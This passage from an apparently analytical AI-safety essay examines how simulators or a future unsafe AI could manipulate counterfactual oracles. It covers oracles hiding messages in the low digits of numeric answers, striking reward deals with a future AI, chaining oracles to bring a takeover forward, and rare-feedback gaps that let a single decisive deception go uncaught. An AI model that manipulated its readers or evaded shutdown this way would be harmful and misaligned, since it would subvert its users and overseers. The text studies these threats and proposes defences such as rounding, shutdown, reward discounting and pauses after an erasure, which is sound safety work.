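We might expect the weight to be small, because agents in different universes want different things. Their efforts might cancel out, and agents who expected this wouldn't try. Xu replies that a universe's weight falls so fast with its complexity that one simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior. Even a hundred equally simple universes could each act with a probability of 1%, and each would get a hundredth of the resources at stake on average.

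The effort may also not be worthwhile, because the agents have to simulate many universes to find their targets and could use the same computing power on things they want directly. Christiano replied that if the prior had few manipulators in it, anyone who tried would gain a large reward, so more civilisations would join in until manipulators held most of the weight. That follows only if the reward is worth the computing power, which nobody has shown.

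Wyeth had long been sceptical for another reason. If the universal prior is a correct way to reason, and it gives serious weight to simulators, then people should take simulators seriously too, and nobody is being fooled. Conversations at a conference partly changed his mind. He came to see that the universal prior has no built-in assumption that its data belong to something that makes predictions. Under that prior, the observations could have come from the middle of a star, so it assigns a low probability to their coming from a robot's sensors. A simulator who cares only about decision-makers would explain why they do. Wyeth compares this to a philosopher who finds it odd to be a thinking being and not a rock, and so concludes that a God who likes thinking beings must have made the universe.

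He still sees many obstacles for the agents. Their universe has to be simple but produce intelligent life fairly quickly, because specifying a very late moment may take too many bits. They have to care a great deal about other universes, have computing power to spare and perhaps coordinate with rivals they can't easily predict. The people they want to influence have to live in a computable universe and be able to reason about the agents.

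Wyeth also expects the effect to fade. A complete hypothesis has to specify when the simulators will intervene, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. An oracle that sees enough of them pass without an intervention should conclude that nobody is going to interfere, though this could take many years. Dai suggested that simulators could prevent this by stopping each simulation soon after they intervened and starting a new one from the untouched history. Overall, Wyeth thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. LessWrong's list, last edited in February 2026, contains no later post.

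The least settled point may be whether the agents have any reason to act. In Christiano's account, a predictor reasons about the agents' universe but nobody runs it, so the agents gain something only if their decision is correlated with the predictor's conclusion about it. Christiano expected many people to see this as the main point of disagreement. One participant in the 2025 discussion proposed that an AI could make the effort pointless by refusing to act on the simulators' wishes. Another replied that the AI needs beliefs before it can decide anything, and that to the AI a manipulative hypothesis looks like any other belief about the world. A counterfactual oracle is even less able to refuse, because its only task is to report what its hypotheses predict.

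## Does hiding the answer stop simulators from choosing it?

Hiding the answer doesn't stop simulators from choosing it. Under a manipulative hypothesis, the simulators control the outcome that the scorer compares with the hidden answer, so an honest oracle passes their choice on to its readers in the real world.

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (September 2019), Wei Dai lists problems he thinks erasure leaves unsolved, including "benign induction", the problem of making a predictor's learning harmless. The oracle might come to believe, perhaps correctly in some sense, that it probably lives in a simulation or on a "zoo Earth". It might also expect the aliens in charge to change its training signal, the correct answer used for scoring, at a particular moment. The oracle on the real Earth has the same evidence as its copies,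 so it gives the same answer, and people there read a message that could let the aliens take over. Dai separately lists the case where an unsafe AI or a hostile government on the real Earth seizes the signal.

A zoo Earth is a real planet that aliens have arranged to look like one where life evolved naturally. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests that aliens could use a few of the universe's many galaxies for this. In its example of a person thinking in a sealed room, the aliens could send in nanobots to influence what the person writes. Telling the oracle to ignore computer simulations would not rule out zoo Earths, because they are not simulated.

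### How simulators set the correct answer

In supervised learning, a label is the correct answer attached to a training example. Dai requires that the oracle have no causal influence on the labels, although whoever produces them may see the question. Simulators can fully meet this requirement.

Suppose Alice asks what a company will earn next year. The oracle has to answer before the random device determines whether its answer is erased, so it predicts what the profit would be after an erasure. Under the honest hypothesis, that is what the company earns when nobody has seen the forecast. Under the manipulative hypothesis, simulators have copied the oracle's situation up to this moment. After the erasure happens in their copy, they show the scorer a profit figure they picked beforehand. The oracle weighs the two hypotheses and answers. In the real world, the device probably doesn't erase the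 answer, and Alice reads a forecast that the simulators have influenced.

The derivation of o = E(F | E) still holds. The hidden answer doesn't affect the profit figure, because the simulators chose that figure in advance. But the derivation leaves out the simulators, who benefit when Alice reads the forecast even though the oracle doesn't. Erasure barely reduces their influence, since at an erasure probability of 1% it still reaches Alice 99 times out of 100.

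Matolcsi tells a story about an oracle that reasons its way into this position. Humans in conflict with a neighbouring alien civilisation ask it whether their President will approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and if they give in. The ordinary evidence favours war. But the oracle reasons that moments this important are rare in the real universe and take little compute to simulate, especially if the simulation contains only the oracle and its observations, so it is probably in such a simulation. It then estimates that the civilisations that would run one probably have values closer to the aliens' than to the humans', and predicts that the President will approve of giving in.

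Matolcsi's oracle has no erasure event, but adding one would change little. The oracle would then predict what it will observe after an erasure, and simulators who can fake a President's approval can fake it in that case too. They would even have less to simulate, since nobody would read the answer.

The oracle and its users may disagree about how likely it is that the users are simulated. When the aliens take over a farmer's planet, he protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed beyond the one sentence it has heard from him. The simulation is likely given what the oracle knows but unlikely given what the farmer knows, and the forecast depends on the oracle's estimate.

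Matolcsi thinks the larger mistake was asking for probabilities. People care about the probability of an outcome multiplied by how much depends on it, and far more depends on a decision in the real universe than on one in a simulation that takes little compute. He would therefore bet as if he lived in the real universe, even though he thinks he probably doesn't. Erasure gives the oracle no reason to do the same, because the oracle is scored only for accuracy, and only on answers that nobody reads.

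### What a tenth of the weight buys

Suppose the honest hypothesis predicts a profit of f, the manipulative hypothesis predicts m, and the oracle gives the manipulative one a weight of w. Under squared error the best answer is the average

o = (1 − w) · f + w · m.

If w = 0.1, f = 100 and m = 1,000, the oracle answers 90 + 100 = 190. No hypothesis predicts a profit of 190, but the expected squared error is 72,900 for that answer and 81,000 for an answer of 100 (own arithmetic). The oracle is reporting its honest expectation, and Alice sees a forecast 90% higher than she would have got without the simulators.

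The answer moves by w(m − f), so a limit on the possible profit also limits how far simulators can move the answer. If the oracle rules out profits above 200, simulators with a weight of 10% can raise a forecast of 100 to 110 at most (own arithmetic).

This assumes that the simulators choose a figure without looking at the answer, but they could do better by looking. Erasure hides the answer from everyone in the oracle's world, but not from someone running that world on a computer. Matolcsi's simulators show the oracle a disapproving President if it recommends war and an approving one if it recommends giving in. The condition that a hidden answer has no effect on the outcome then fails inside the manipulative hypothesis, even if it holds in the real world.

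With this power, simulators can punish the oracle for any answer but theirs. Suppose they want a forecast of 1,000. If the oracle answers 1,000, they show a profit of 1,000. If it gives any other answer, they show a profit that differs from that answer by d. The best answer other than 1,000 is then 100, with an expected squared error of 0.1 × d². Answering 1,000 gives an expected squared error of 0.9 × 900² = 729,000, so the oracle prefers 1,000 when d is greater than 2,700 (own arithmetic). Simulators who fixed their figure in advance would need to show a profit of 9,100 to get the same forecast.

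The threat works only on an oracle that considers how its answer affects the label. Armstrong's sequence predictor assumes that, given erasure, the prediction doesn't affect what comes next. If it applies that assumption inside every hypothesis, it won't respond to the threat, but it will still average in any figure the simulators fixed beforehand.

### Averages, best guesses and samples

An oracle could report an expected value, the most likely answer, or an answer drawn at random from its distribution. Squared error rewards the expected value, while scoring only exact matches rewards the most likely answer. Text generators often sample at random, which people may want when asking what somebody would write. How much weight the oracle must give simulators before they can influence its answer depends on which of these it reports.

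| The oracle reports | What the simulators need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The expected value | Any weight w, if outcomes can be extreme enough: the answer moves by w(m − f) | 10% of the weight and an outcome of 1,000 turn 100 into 190 |
| The most likely answer | A weight above p/(1 + p), where p is the honest hypothesis's probability for its own best guess | 47% if p is 90%, but 1% if p is 1% |
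| One sampled answer | Nothing more: they control the answer with probability w | With 10% of the weight, they write one answer in ten |

The figures are my own arithmetic. The formula for the most likely answer assumes that the manipulative hypothesis puts all its probability on one answer. That answer is the most likely if the hypothesis's weight, w, is greater than (1 − w) · p, where p is the probability that the other hypotheses give to their top answer. For a yes-or-no question with a fairly clear answer, simulators need nearly half the weight, so an oracle that reports its most likely answer to such questions is hard to manipulate.

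Long texts are different, because the honest hypothesis spreads its probability over a huge number of them. Suppose the question is what a researcher will write, and each of the first 100 words is a coin flip between two options. Every version of the passage then has a probability of 2^(−100), which is less than one in 10^30. If simulators always send the same message, a weight not much greater than that could be enough for the oracle to report their message as the most likely text, even though the researcher would almost certainly write something else.

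To win this way, the simulators have to be predictable. If the oracle can work out their message only with probability q, they need w · q to exceed (1 − w) · p. Unlike the researcher, they have a reason to make their choice easy to work out, for instance by sending the shortest text that serves their purpose.

Sampling avoids this problem because the spread of the honest hypothesis doesn't matter. Simulators with a weight of one in a million have a one-in-a-million chance of writing the answer. But the chance that they write at least one answer grows with the number of samples. With a weight of 1%, it is 63% over 100 samples (own arithmetic). One may be enough if it is like K, the answer that lets the oracle escape.

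When the answer is a number, the scorer can also use the absolute error instead of the squared error. The best answer is then the median, the figure that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. Simulators with 10% of the weight can push that answer only up to the honest hypothesis's 56th percentile, however extreme their figure is (own arithmetic). This protects a profit forecast well, but it doesn't work for text answers because they have no median.

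### Questions that nobody scores

Rare scoring seems harmless if the scored questions are chosen at random, because good behaviour on them should carry over to the rest. Dai took this guarantee from Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*.

That guarantee covers the system's general behavior, but simulators may need only one question. Suppose the oracle answers 100,000 questions with an erasure probability of 1%, and a manipulative hypothesis agrees with the honest one on all but a single important question. The scorer checks about 1,000 randomly selected answers. There is a 99% chance that the important one is not checked, and then the two hypotheses get identical scores (own arithmetic).

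Christiano makes a closely related argument in *Handling adversarial errors*. A guarantee that limits a learner's mistakes applies only to mistakes that receive feedback. If the learner gets feedback on 1% of its decisions, it can make an average of 99 uncorrected bad decisions before each one that gets feedback. A limit of ten mistakes therefore allows about 1,000 bad decisions. He considers this the biggest reason to make oversight fairly frequent.

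Christiano's example is an AI asked whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. The checker asks the same question about each half of the range, tests the answers for consistency, picks one half at random, and repeats this until one number is left, which a person can check. An AI that is wrong only about whether 1 is prime gets the total wrong, and the checker misses the error with probability 7,999/8,000. If the AI starts out evenly split on whether 1 is prime, it makes about 8,000 errors on average before it learns. Christiano concludes that feedback has to go to the cases most likely to be surprising.

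People could apply this to an oracle by erasing answers to important questions more often. The derivation of the honest answer would still hold, because it works for any erasure probability that doesn't depend on the answer. But people would lose more of the answers they most want to read.

A predictor scored on every question does better than a counterfactual oracle against repeated manipulation, because it drops the simulators' hypothesis after about one deception. If the oracle's erasure probability is 1%, the simulators can succeed 99 times on average before the scorer catches them. Scoring every question doesn't help against a single decisive deception, because Alice acts on the answer before anyone knows the outcome.

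Two commenters on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* disagree about how well feedback protects a predictor from manipulators. One argues that with enough data, the universal prior's guarantee about mistakes prevents manipulators from influencing the predictor, except in worlds that contain such a predictor or react to its output. The other replies that manipulators can wait for important decisions on which the predictor gets no feedback. He agrees that manipulators don't matter if people get feedback on every important decision and have time to recover from a catastrophe.

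One of the first commenter's exceptions doesn't apply to a counterfactual oracle, because the world the oracle predicts doesn't react to its answer. The drawback is that the oracle receives no feedback on the answers that people act on. The first commenter would prefer to train the predictor on a lot of data before asking it anything that matters, but the data would have to include every kind of decision that the manipulators could recognise as worth attacking.

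The oracle could also learn from what happens after people read its answers, as Armstrong's sequence predictor does. That doesn't help if the simulators interfere only after an erasure, because their hypothesis then correctly predicts everything that happens when answers are read. Only an erasure on the chosen question can expose the hypothesis.

### When erasure is itself evidence

Simulators also control the random device in their simulation, so they can make sure the erasure happens. If they do, the erasure, which the oracle assumes when it answers, is evidence that the oracle is in a simulation.

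*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger, 2022) describes this effect in a different setting. People give a very capable language model invented press releases and articles from an imagined world, such as one where researchers have spent years cooperating on AI safety, and use it to predict what else would be written there. If the imagined events are unlikely, the model may assign more probability to the hypothesis that an AI in that world arranged them to influence whoever reads the prediction. If the events have probability x without such an AI and would certainly happen with one, they raise the odds that it exists by a factor of 1/x. The paper leaves out simulators by assuming that the model can't consider whether its whole world is a simulation.

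The same step works for an erasure event and simulators who force it (own calculation). Let M be the manipulative hypothesis, with starting odds of 1 to 10,000 against the honest one, and let the erasure probability be 1 in 1,000. By Bayes' rule,

odds(M | E) = odds(M) × P(E | M) / P(E | honest) = 1/10,000 × 1 / (1/1,000) = 1/10.

The weight of the manipulative hypothesis rises from 0.01% to 9%, which raises the forecast in the profit example from 100.09 to about 182.

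An oracle doesn't have to reason about Bayes' rule for this to happen, because its reward already includes the factor. The reward R′ = I_E · R pays only if erasure happens. Under M it always happens, and under the honest hypothesis it happens with probability ε. The expected reward for an answer o is therefore

−w · (o − m)² − (1 − w) · ε · (o − f)²,

and the answer that makes it largest is

o = (w · m + (1 − w) · ε · f) / (w + (1 − w) · ε).

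The original derivation's conclusion that the best answer doesn't depend on ε is true if every hypothesis agrees on ε, but simulators who control the device break that agreement. The table shows the effect for starting odds of 1 to 10,000, an honest forecast of 100 and a simulators' figure of 1,000 (own arithmetic).

| Erasure probability | Odds of the manipulative hypothesis, given erasure | Its weight | Forecast |
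|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 101 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 100 | 1% | 109 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% | 182 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 550 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 918 |

Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer so that Alice would seldom need to repeat a question, but on these figures that would give simulators more control. Lucassen and Hubinger advise never assuming an event less probable than the odds of a manipulator multiplied by the odds of succeeding some other way. If Alice has an even chance of doing well without the oracle, the limit here is 1 in 10,000, at which simulators have half the weight. They add that even approaching the limit would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

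Simulators who always force the erasure can be exposed, because an oracle that notices an unerased answer will drop the hypothesis that predicted certain erasure. That would limit them to one attempt, so they do better to force the erasure only half the time. If the real erasure probability is 1 in 1,000, conditioning on erasure then raises their odds 500-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20. An unerased answer only halves their original odds, to 1 in 20,000 (own arithmetic), and an oracle that learns only from erased answers wouldn't lower them at all.

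In a comment on Lucassen and Hubinger's post, Adam Jermyn points out that the manipulator has to guess which events people will ask the model to assume. If it guesses right with probability p, the odds are multiplied by p/x, which may be less than 1. The need to guess gives little protection with a counterfactual oracle, because the assumed event is always the same and the simulators can learn the rule from the design.

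The gain disappears if the oracle treats erasure as an intervention. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm unless someone pushed the needle down. Similarly, an oracle could compute what each hypothesis predicts if something outside the hypothesis triggers the erasure, and leave the weights unchanged. The manipulative hypothesis would stay at 1 to 10,000 and the forecast at 100.09. Holtman's variant, in which the erasure happens only inside the planning model, could work like this if the model's weights come from the oracle's actual observations. Armstrong's sequence predictor, by contrast, conditions on the message e in the ordinary way.

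There would also be no gain if the oracle's hypotheses made no predictions about erasure. In Dai's machine learning version, the system receives a question and predicts its label, but it does not have to predict which questions will become training examples. It therefore has no probability of erasure to compare across hypotheses. A very capable oracle with a detailed picture of its own situation would probably have such a probability.

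Neither change removes the simulators. They keep their initial weight, and the scorer still checks their chosen question only if the device happens to erase it.

### How small is negligible?

This matters only if the oracle gives manipulative hypotheses significant weight. Christiano describes an AI that behaves strangely because it expects its simulation to end within minutes. He calls this and his other examples outlandish, and doesn't know whether anything so outlandish could happen. Like Wyeth, he expects such beliefs to fade as the predicted moments pass, provided that the honest hypothesis starts with a reasonable probability and people can survive a few such episodes. If the AI is very confident that it is in a simulation, he thinks the learning algorithm itself has failed and that the solution is to design a better one.

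The commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* who stressed feedback also thinks the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. In his view, a predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than its users is using their computing power very badly, because they could have used it to be that smart themselves. Kosoy's point that a predictor can reason about such agents without running them applies here too. Matolcsi concedes that his story probably doesn't matter in the real world in the intermediate term, and that a truthful oracle is hard to build for more ordinary reasons.

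These replies leave open how small the manipulative hypothesis's weight has to be. Suppose Alice wants the forecast of 100 to be off by no more than 1, and the simulators' figure is 1,000. If the oracle treats erasure as an intervention, the hypothesis needs odds below about 1 in 900. If the oracle instead conditions on an erasure that the simulators force, and erasure otherwise has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the odds must be below about 1 in 900,000 (own arithmetic).

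Under the universal prior, the honest hypothesis then has to be about 20 bits shorter than the simulators' hypothesis, instead of 10. Each halving of the erasure probability adds one bit to the required margin. Cohen and Christiano disagreed by dozens of bits about how the two lengths compare, so it is unknown whether the honest hypothesis is shorter by even 10 bits.

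## What if an unsafe AI takes over in the world where the answer goes unread?

An unsafe AI that takes over in the unread world can choose the outcome that the scorer checks, and an honest oracle will report that choice to people in the read world. The AI doesn't have to simulate anyone, because it belongs to the oracle's own future. The dispute about description lengths doesn't matter here either, because if such an AI is coming, any hypothesis that leaves it out is wrong. A more capable oracle will predict the AI's choice more accurately.

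### The questions people wanted to ask

The danger grows with longer answers and longer prediction horizons, and the most useful questions need both. Armstrong's 2019 contest offered $350 for the best question for each of his two oracle designs, and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Entrants had to state how long each episode would last and how the oracle would be scored at its end. Wei Dai won the prize for the counterfactual oracle. Armstrong thought the best entries had the oracle predict what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves.

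In one of Dai's entries in *Contest*, the oracle predicts the best posts that will appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in some future period. If the answer is erased, a machine learning system compares the predicted posts with those readers rated highest. Another entry asks for the articles in a future newspaper or journal, which could warn people of disasters or speed up research. The commenter cousin_it offered a more general version. Alice commits to waiting a week and then, if the oracle stays silent, writing the most useful message she can to her past self. The oracle predicts the message, which might contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters.

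Someone asked Dai what would happen if another AI had written some of the posts to manipulate their readers. Dai answered that the oracle could predict a private forum inside a safety research team. A private forum would keep outsiders from posting, but it would not stop an AI that had taken control of the team's computers.

Asking for the *best* posts adds to the risk. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. If the game dates from 1990, outstanding human players most likely played it, but if it dates from 2022, a computer almost certainly did. As AI systems improve at research, asking for the best future research will increasingly mean asking for something an AI wrote.

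### When the AI writes the correct answer

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai calls this problem "reward takeover on real Earth". Suppose Alice asks the oracle for the message she would send herself in a week. In the unread world, an unsafe AI takes control on day 3 and writes the message in her name on day 7. The scorer compares that message with the oracle's hidden answer, and the two match because the oracle expected this and wrote the same text. In the read world, Alice reads the text on day 0, before the AI exists there, and it may persuade her to build the AI at once.

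This is ordinary prediction because the AI wrote the message without looking at the hidden answer. The derivation of o = E(F | E) therefore holds, as it does for simulators who choose a number in advance.

Hubinger and colleagues describe the same danger for present-day predictors. A future AI only has to publish text that would manipulate people if a predictor showed it to them today. Even if the predictor is less intelligent than the AI, its best guess at what the AI would write could be dangerous, just as it would be unwise to trust a person trying hard to act like a malign superintelligence. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that people who rely on such predictions are safe only if they were already going to be safe.

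We can estimate how much risk the weekly message adds. A commenter in *Contest* notes that if Alice reads one message drawn from the oracle's distribution, her chance of disaster is the usual chance over the period that the oracle predicted. Suppose there is a 10% chance per decade that an unsafe AI takes over, spread evenly. The chance that a hostile AI wrote any one message is about 0.02%. If Alice reads one every week for ten years, the chance that at least one came from a hostile AI is about 10%. She also faces the ordinary 10% risk in her own world, so her total risk is about 19% if every hostile message succeeds (own arithmetic). The messages would have to make the world much safer to be worth reading.

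Oracles could also make the unread world more dangerous. cousin_it pointed out that if people working on safe AI depend on oracles, an unsafe AI becomes more likely when the oracles are silent, and their predictions describe that world. He concluded that people shouldn't use oracles that give long answers. Dai found this too absolute, because using one might still be the best option in some circumstances.

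### When the takeover destroys the scorer

An AI can use the oracle this way only if the scorer keeps working. Another of Dai's contest entries asks the oracle to forecast crimes, and he notes that it can't forecast a crime that disables the oracle or its feedback. An oracle learns only from scored answers, so it never learns from successful attacks on the scorer.

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack, and nine attacks in ten destroy the scorer. There is then a 90% chance that no attack happens and a 1% chance that an attack fails and the scorer survives. An oracle that learns only from the cases where the scorer survives would put the chance of an attack at 1/91, or 1.1% (own arithmetic). Dai thinks such a forecast could still serve as a warning if people remember that the attack may be much more likely to succeed than the forecast suggests.

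If the AI wrecks the scorer, the oracle's answers are therefore too reassuring but contain nothing the AI wrote, whereas the answers may contain whatever the AI chooses if it keeps the scorer running.

### When the AI pays the oracle

The AI can also offer the oracle a deal. In the unread world, it takes over before the scorer has finished, opens the box and reads the hidden answer. If the answer contains a message that would lead people in the read world to run an unsafe AI sooner, the AI rewards the oracle. Armstrong describes two ways it could do this, by changing the quantity F to match the answer or by setting the reward to its maximum.

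A takeover gives the oracle a motive to manipulate its readers. The safety claim in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) depends on nobody being able to manipulate the automated scorer, and a takeover breaks that condition. The hidden answer also affects the outcome, as it does when simulators look at it.

Plain prediction is dangerous mainly when F is a text. A deal, however, works even if Alice asks only for a number, because the oracle could hide a message in the less significant digits, as Armstrong suggests. By my calculation, a thousand decimal places can hold about 400 characters, although Alice would have to notice and decode the message.

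Hiding a message this way costs the oracle almost nothing. Suppose its honest forecast of a profit has an expected squared error of 25, and the message shifts the forecast by 0.001. The shift adds 0.000001 to the expected error if no AI appears. If an AI does appear and pays up, the error falls from 25 to 0. The oracle gains on average if the chance of such an AI is greater than

0.000001 / 25,

or 1 in 25 million. If Alice allows only whole numbers, the smallest change adds 1 to the expected error, and the chance has to be greater than 1 in 26 (own arithmetic). Rounding also removes nearly all the space for a message. It is a simple precaution against deals on numerical questions, but it doesn't help with a question whose answer is a research paper.

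### Counterfactual mugging

The erasure has already happened by the time the AI in the unread world can act. Nothing it writes or gives up will change its own world, and the benefit goes to an AI in a world where the erasure didn't happen. Dai argues that the attack therefore needs an AI that would pay in the counterfactual mugging problem.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduces the problem with a character called Omega, who never lies and can predict people's decisions. Omega has tossed a fair coin, and it came up tails. He asks you for $100, and explains that if the coin had come up heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay on tails. Paying now gains you nothing. Before the toss, though, the policy of paying had an expected value of

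−$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950.

If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused to pay. Nesov rules this out by having Omega explain the game only after the toss. He asks whether giving up the $100 is still the winning decision.

One commenter defends paying by considering the other case, in which Omega tells you that you would have received $10,000 had you been the kind of person who pays. You would then wish you were that kind of person. Another commenter invents No-mega, who gives $10,000 only to people who would refuse Omega. The better policy then depends on how likely you are to meet each of them. With Nesov's amounts, paying is better if the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega is below about 33% (own arithmetic).

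Decision theories also disagree. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, recommends refusing to pay. So does evidential decision theory, which counts anything the choice is evidence for. Updateless decision theory recommends paying, because the decision influences what happens in both the heads and the tails branch.

For the unsafe AI, the erasure device plays the role of Nesov's coin. The AI writes a message when the answer is erased and gains when it isn't, so if erasure is rare, the bet is much better than Nesov's. With an erasure probability of 1% and Nesov's sums, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $100 = $9,899 (own arithmetic). An AI that has taken over the world would hardly notice the effort of writing one message. If it reasons updatelessly and cares about the world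 where the answer is read, it has a strong reason to write the message, but a causal reasoner has none.

The AI may also not have existed when the device acted. An AI willing to bind itself to promises about future coin tosses could still ignore one that happened before it was built. Armstrong notes that purely forward-looking AIs would have no motive to use oracles to gain control of the past. People could rely on this only if they had some control over which AIs come into existence. It could even make things worse if both friendly and unfriendly AIs are possible and only the unfriendly ones are willing to give up resources to influence the past, because then the only messages that arrive would be hostile.

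The oracle doesn't need an unusual decision theory. When it is only predicting, it reports what it expects, and in a deal it receives its reward in the world where it is scored. An AI with no interest in the world where the answer is read might still write something harmful, such as propaganda for the people it rules, and Alice would then read it even though it wasn't meant for her.

cousin_it describes a milder version for low-bandwidth oracles. In one contest entry, people list several courses of action, the oracle picks one, and judges later reward it according to the consequences. If an unsafe AI is about to arise and one of the actions would stop it, the oracle does better to recommend another, because the AI will then win and give it the maximum reward. People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the AI that benefits is also the AI that pays. This version doesn't need counterfactual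 mugging at all, though the oracle can only choose from the actions on the list.

### A chain of horizons

With a single oracle, the AI can send a message back no further than the prediction horizon. cousin_it noticed that a series of oracles could pass the message back much further, and Armstrong worked out how.

Suppose an unsafe AI will take over on day 10 if every oracle answers honestly. One oracle answers each day, and the scorer checks each answer two days later. Assume people act on a message the same day.

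| Oracle answers on | Scorer checks on | Unsafe AI already due on | The oracle's message brings it forward to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 9 | Day 11 | Day 10 | Day 9 |
| Day 8 | Day 10 | Day 9 | Day 8 |
| Day 7 | Day 9 | Day 8 | Day 7 |
| … | … | … | … |
| Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 2 | Day 1 |

The oracle on day 9 expects an AI on day 10 that can reward it, so it sends a message that leads people to run an unsafe AI that same day. The oracle on day 8 considers the world in which its own answer is erased. In that world, people still read the message from day 9, so an AI will exist that day to reward the day 8 oracle. The same reasoning applies to each earlier oracle, back to the first. The oracles' horizons have to overlap, but they don't all have to be two days.

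Each link in this chain has strict requirements. The message has to get an AI running almost immediately, because an oracle's objective doesn't depend on anything that happens after the scorer checks its answer. That AI must then be powerful enough to seize an earlier oracle's scorer within a day. A message that only makes a takeover more likely a year later doesn't continue the chain.

The chain can bring an unsafe AI forward, but it can't create one. If no unsafe AI would ever appear while the oracles were honest, the last oracle has nobody to pay it, so it answers honestly. Then the oracle before it has nobody to pay it either, and so on back to the first. (Oracles that run at the same time and cooperate with each other might get around this.)

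cousin_it warns that messages could work their way back from decades ahead, so people would lose all the time they might have used to make AI safe. The chain can also turn a small risk into a large one. An oracle that maximises its score sends the message whenever the chance of a reward is high enough to make up for the score the message loses. On the earlier figures, that threshold is 1 in 25 million. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an AI will be there to give the reward, the oracle always sends the message, and people read it 99 times in 100. If the message works, an unsafe AI that had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing almost certainly appears in the world where people read the answer. Plain prediction doesn't amplify the risk like this if people read one sampled answer, because the hostile text then appears only as often as the takeover would have happened.

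### Breaking the chain

Armstrong suggests that each oracle should predict a world in which its own answer and every oracle message published within its horizon are erased. In the example, the oracle on day 8 then expects no message on day 9 and no AI until day 10, when the scorer is already checking its answer. The oracle on day 9 can still deal with the AI that was coming anyway, so the takeover happens only one day earlier.

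This remedy requires someone to define the full set of oracles, including any that strangers run in secret. The assumed world also becomes very unlikely, as it does with repeated questions. If two separate devices each have a 1% chance of erasing an answer, both do so only once in 10,000 times (own arithmetic). A shared device would keep the probability at 1%.

People can get the same result by changing what they do after an erasure. cousin_it proposed that whenever the answer of an oracle with a horizon of N days is erased, people stop using oracles for N days. Each oracle predicts the world after its own erasure, and in that world no other oracle is used until its prediction has been scored. When nothing is erased, people can use oracles freely. "Erasure insurance" would compensate clients for the answers they miss.

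The pause takes up more time when the horizon is longer. With one question a day and an erasure probability of 1%, people lose about 2% of their days if the horizon is two days, 23% if it is 30 days and 78% if it is a year (own arithmetic). The pause would also have to cover every oracle that might pass a message back, not only those of the person who adopts it. For short horizons, it looks like the least disruptive of these remedies.

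Alternatively, everyone could agree on a date that no horizon may cross. Suppose that in the example this date is the midnight between days 4 and 5, so the oracles on days 3 and 4 stay silent. The chain can still bring the AI forward to day 5, but the scorer has checked the answer from day 2 by then, so the first two oracles have no one to make a deal with. This protects only oracles before the chosen date, and only if no unsafe AI appears before it for other reasons. cousin_it objects that a similar rule, under which nobody uses an oracle within another's horizon, needs worldwide coordination and that people will be tempted to bend it. The safety of people today would depend on whether later people follow the rule.

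### Stopping the single jump

None of these measures deals with an unsafe AI that arises within one oracle's horizon without help from the other oracles. cousin_it raised this problem as soon as the thread turned to pauses and insurance. Another commenter agreed that the concern was fair and suggested that an insurance payout might be large enough to halt all research on advanced AI after an erasure. But the oracle would then describe a world where research had stopped, so its predictions about research would be of little use in the world where its answer is read.

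Armstrong also suggests using only oracles whose horizons are a few minutes long. An unsafe AI would then have only those few minutes to take over and reward the oracle. In general, he says, people can allow an oracle longer answers if its horizon is shorter.

A short horizon protects us because it leaves an AI too little time to take over, not because an AI is unlikely to appear. If the chance of a takeover is 10% per decade, the chance that one begins in any given ten minutes is about 1 in 5 million (own arithmetic). That is still higher than the 1 in 25 million at which a deal was worthwhile in the profit example. Short horizons also rule out the questions that won the contest, since nobody can write a year's research in ten minutes.

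For longer horizons, Armstrong would guard the oracle with a destruction system. If a takeover seemed imminent, people would shut the oracle down with no reward or a negative one. To prevent this, the unsafe AI would have to disable the off switch of a different AI, in a box that people designed, before anyone could use it, whereas the usual worry is that an AI will disable its own. A commenter in *Contest* proposes a similar safeguard, a box that destroys itself if anybody tampers with it after an erasure and leaves the oracle with a preset reward.

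Shutdown works well when the danger comes from plain prediction. If people always shut the oracle down before the AI reaches the scorer, the oracle gets the same reward in those cases whatever it answered, so it gains nothing by predicting what the AI would write. Its best answer describes the unread world without a takeover. The gap that spoiled the crime forecasts makes the oracle safer here. If a takeover again has a probability of 10% and shutdown succeeds nine times in ten, hostile text has a weight of 1.1% in the oracle's forecast, down from 10% without shutdown (own arithmetic).

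To protect against deals, Armstrong steeply discounts later reward. The oracle forecasts a quantity for a whole year and earns reward for accuracy throughout. The reward becomes final only at the end of the year, and a shutdown cancels all of it. If each week counts half as much as the one before, an AI that takes over after six months controls only about one part in 67 million of the total reward (own arithmetic), so the oracle would have little reason to risk the rest by making a deal with it.

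The deterrent works only if accurate forecasts score higher than a cancelled reward stream. Under the squared-error reward −(o − F)², a perfect score is zero, so losing the reward would be as good as perfect accuracy. The designers would have to add a constant to the reward or penalize shutdown. The deterrent also requires that sending the message makes a shutdown more likely. If the AI has to open the box to find out what the oracle wrote, an honest oracle runs the same risk as a dishonest one, and the oracle has no reason to be honest because of the discount.

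### Outvoting the hostile messages

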